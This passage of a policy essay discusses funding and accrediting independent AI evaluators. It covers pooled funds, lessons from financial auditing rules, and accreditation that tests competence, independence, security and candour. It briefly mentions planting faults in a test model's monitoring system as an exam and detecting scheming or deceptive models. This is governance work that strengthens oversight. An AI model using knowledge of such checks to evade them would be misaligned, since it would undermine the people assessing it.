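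The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pooled money. Rechecking was probably important, and it is harder with AI. An inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again the next day, but a second AI evaluator may need weeks of access to training records. A fund should therefore set aside money for repeat evaluations.

A pool also leaves evaluators dependent on companies for access. The fund could choose METR for a review, but the developer could refuse to let METR in. If contributions were voluntary, a dissatisfied company could stop paying. With four equal contributors, the fund would lose a quarter of its income, which is a serious loss but much better than losing all of it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. They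 also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

Governments could pay evaluators from taxes, which would remove the companies' influence over the money but give politicians control of it. Given what some White House officials think of METR, a federal grant programme might have excluded it. Government money could also make other countries trust an evaluator less. Donations avoid both problems, but Koivula and Tlaie call them unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

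The most secure arrangement would be a legally required levy on every frontier developer, with an independent body deciding how to spend it. In the United States, compulsory fees on public companies and brokers already fund the board that oversees financial auditors. Until a legislature creates such a levy, a voluntary pool would be a clear improvement on developers paying evaluators directly, and Anthropic, which says it would prefer a pool, could help start it.

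### Lessons from financial auditing

Companies still pay their own financial auditors. Lawmakers have tried to make this safe by restricting what other work auditors may do and by requiring inspections of their audits. After Enron collapsed, Congress tightened the American rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The table applies some of the main rules to AI.

| Rule for auditors of American public companies | Equivalent for an AI evaluator |
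|---|---|
| They may not sell the client most kinds of consulting, such as designing its financial systems | No firm could assess safeguards that it had helped to build |
| They may not go into business with the client, though they may be ordinary customers | Accenture could use Claude Code but could not develop Claude products with Anthropic |
| A committee of independent directors hires them and sets their fee | The managers under review could not choose the evaluator |
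| The lead partner steps down after five years | A new person would lead the team, but the organisation could stay |
| A firm can't audit a client whose finance chief worked on its audit within the past year | METR could not assess a company whose head of safety had just left METR's team |
| A public board inspects audit firms and can ban them | Someone would check the evaluators' work |

Under rules like these, METR could continue if it handled job talks better, and Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling Claude. Goodfire could not both help OpenAI improve its training methods and judge the results.

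Koivula and Tlaie want each assessor to stop assessing a company after a set period, as British rules require of financial auditors. But an embedded evaluator needs months to learn a developer's systems, and few organisations could replace it. Changing the team's leader every two or three years would bring in fresh judgement and keep most of the team's knowledge.

The rules have not made financial auditing reliable everywhere, and people still argue about whether auditors can be independent of clients who pay them. But the rules have made misconduct easier to prove, because an investigator can show that a firm sold a banned service far more easily than they can show that an auditor softened a paragraph to please a client.

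### What accreditation would need to test

An accreditor for AI evaluators would have to test all four qualities, and paperwork alone wouldn't be enough. It could test competence with a practical exam, planting ten faults in a test model and its monitoring system and requiring each applicant to find at least seven without raising many false alarms. A team that finds 80 per cent of such faults on average would pass about 88 per cent of the time, while one that finds 40 per cent would pass about 5 per cent of the time. Each exam would need new faults, or applicants would learn the answers from one another.

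Accreditation should also be specific to one kind of work. A team that can judge whether a model helps to make pathogens may know nothing about deceptive agents. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand attacks and emerging abilities, while assurance professionals understand governance and internal controls. Neither background, she says, qualifies someone to assess everything. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent review of assessment quality, but warns against making the process so expensive that smaller developers can't afford an accredited assessor.

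Checking independence would mean looking at an evaluator's income, owners, donors and business partnerships, and at its staff's past jobs, current job talks and relatives' interests. A fixed limit would work for some of these. For example, the accreditor could bar an organisation from evaluating any developer that provides more than a tenth of its revenue. For personal ties, a better rule would require public disclosure and take the affected people off the work.

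To test security, the accreditor could hire specialists to try to break into the evaluator's systems. It should not penalise evaluators for admitting past incidents. METR disclosed two this year, and penalising it for this would discourage others from disclosing theirs.

Candour is the hardest quality to test, because the accreditor has to know what the evaluator left out. It would need to pick some past evaluations at random, read the full evidence, and compare it with what the evaluator published. That would make it one more organisation with access to companies' secrets. It would also have to keep its choice of files secret from the evaluators it inspects. In 2017, the accounting firm KPMG dismissed several senior staff after former employees of the American oversight board helped them obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

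### Who could run it

AI companies have the money and expertise to run accreditation, but they would be approving their own examiners. Industry can sometimes create a trusted inspector. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. The founders worked near their own boilers, and the association insured against the losses. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection to the developer, and Koivula and Tlaie concede that the scale of such a catastrophe makes the risk difficult to insure. AI companies would therefore have less reason than the boiler owners to demand strict inspectors.

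The AI Evaluator Forum is well placed to draft accreditation requirements because it knows the subject best and has already written a standard. But it should not decide who meets them, because its members are the organisations that would seek accreditation, and they share staff and advisers. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and co-founded AIUC, which certifies AI agents.

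Accountants have long policed their own independence. Their American professional body, the AICPA, has joined with AIUC to combine examinations of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This is useful for businesses that buy AI tools, but it does not show that accountants could tell whether an evaluator is good at detecting a scheming model. Some of the largest accounting firms also sell services based on the models that need evaluation.

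National accreditation bodies look like the most credible hosts for a program accrediting AI evaluators. They approve laboratories and inspectors in many industries and do not sell evaluations themselves. In the United States, NIST already accredits private laboratories that test encryption products. CAISI and UK AISI, which have tested many frontier models, could supply the practical exams for applicants, and the accreditation body would make the final decision under published rules. Officials would then need a stated reason to exclude an evaluator such as METR, and METR could appeal.

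These bodies also have agreements to accept one another's decisions, so a laboratory accredited in one country does not need a new accreditation in another. Extending those agreements to AI evaluators would help an American evaluator win trust in London or Brussels. Governments could still insist on using their own citizens for classified tests, but they would find it harder to reject public findings merely because the evaluator is foreign.
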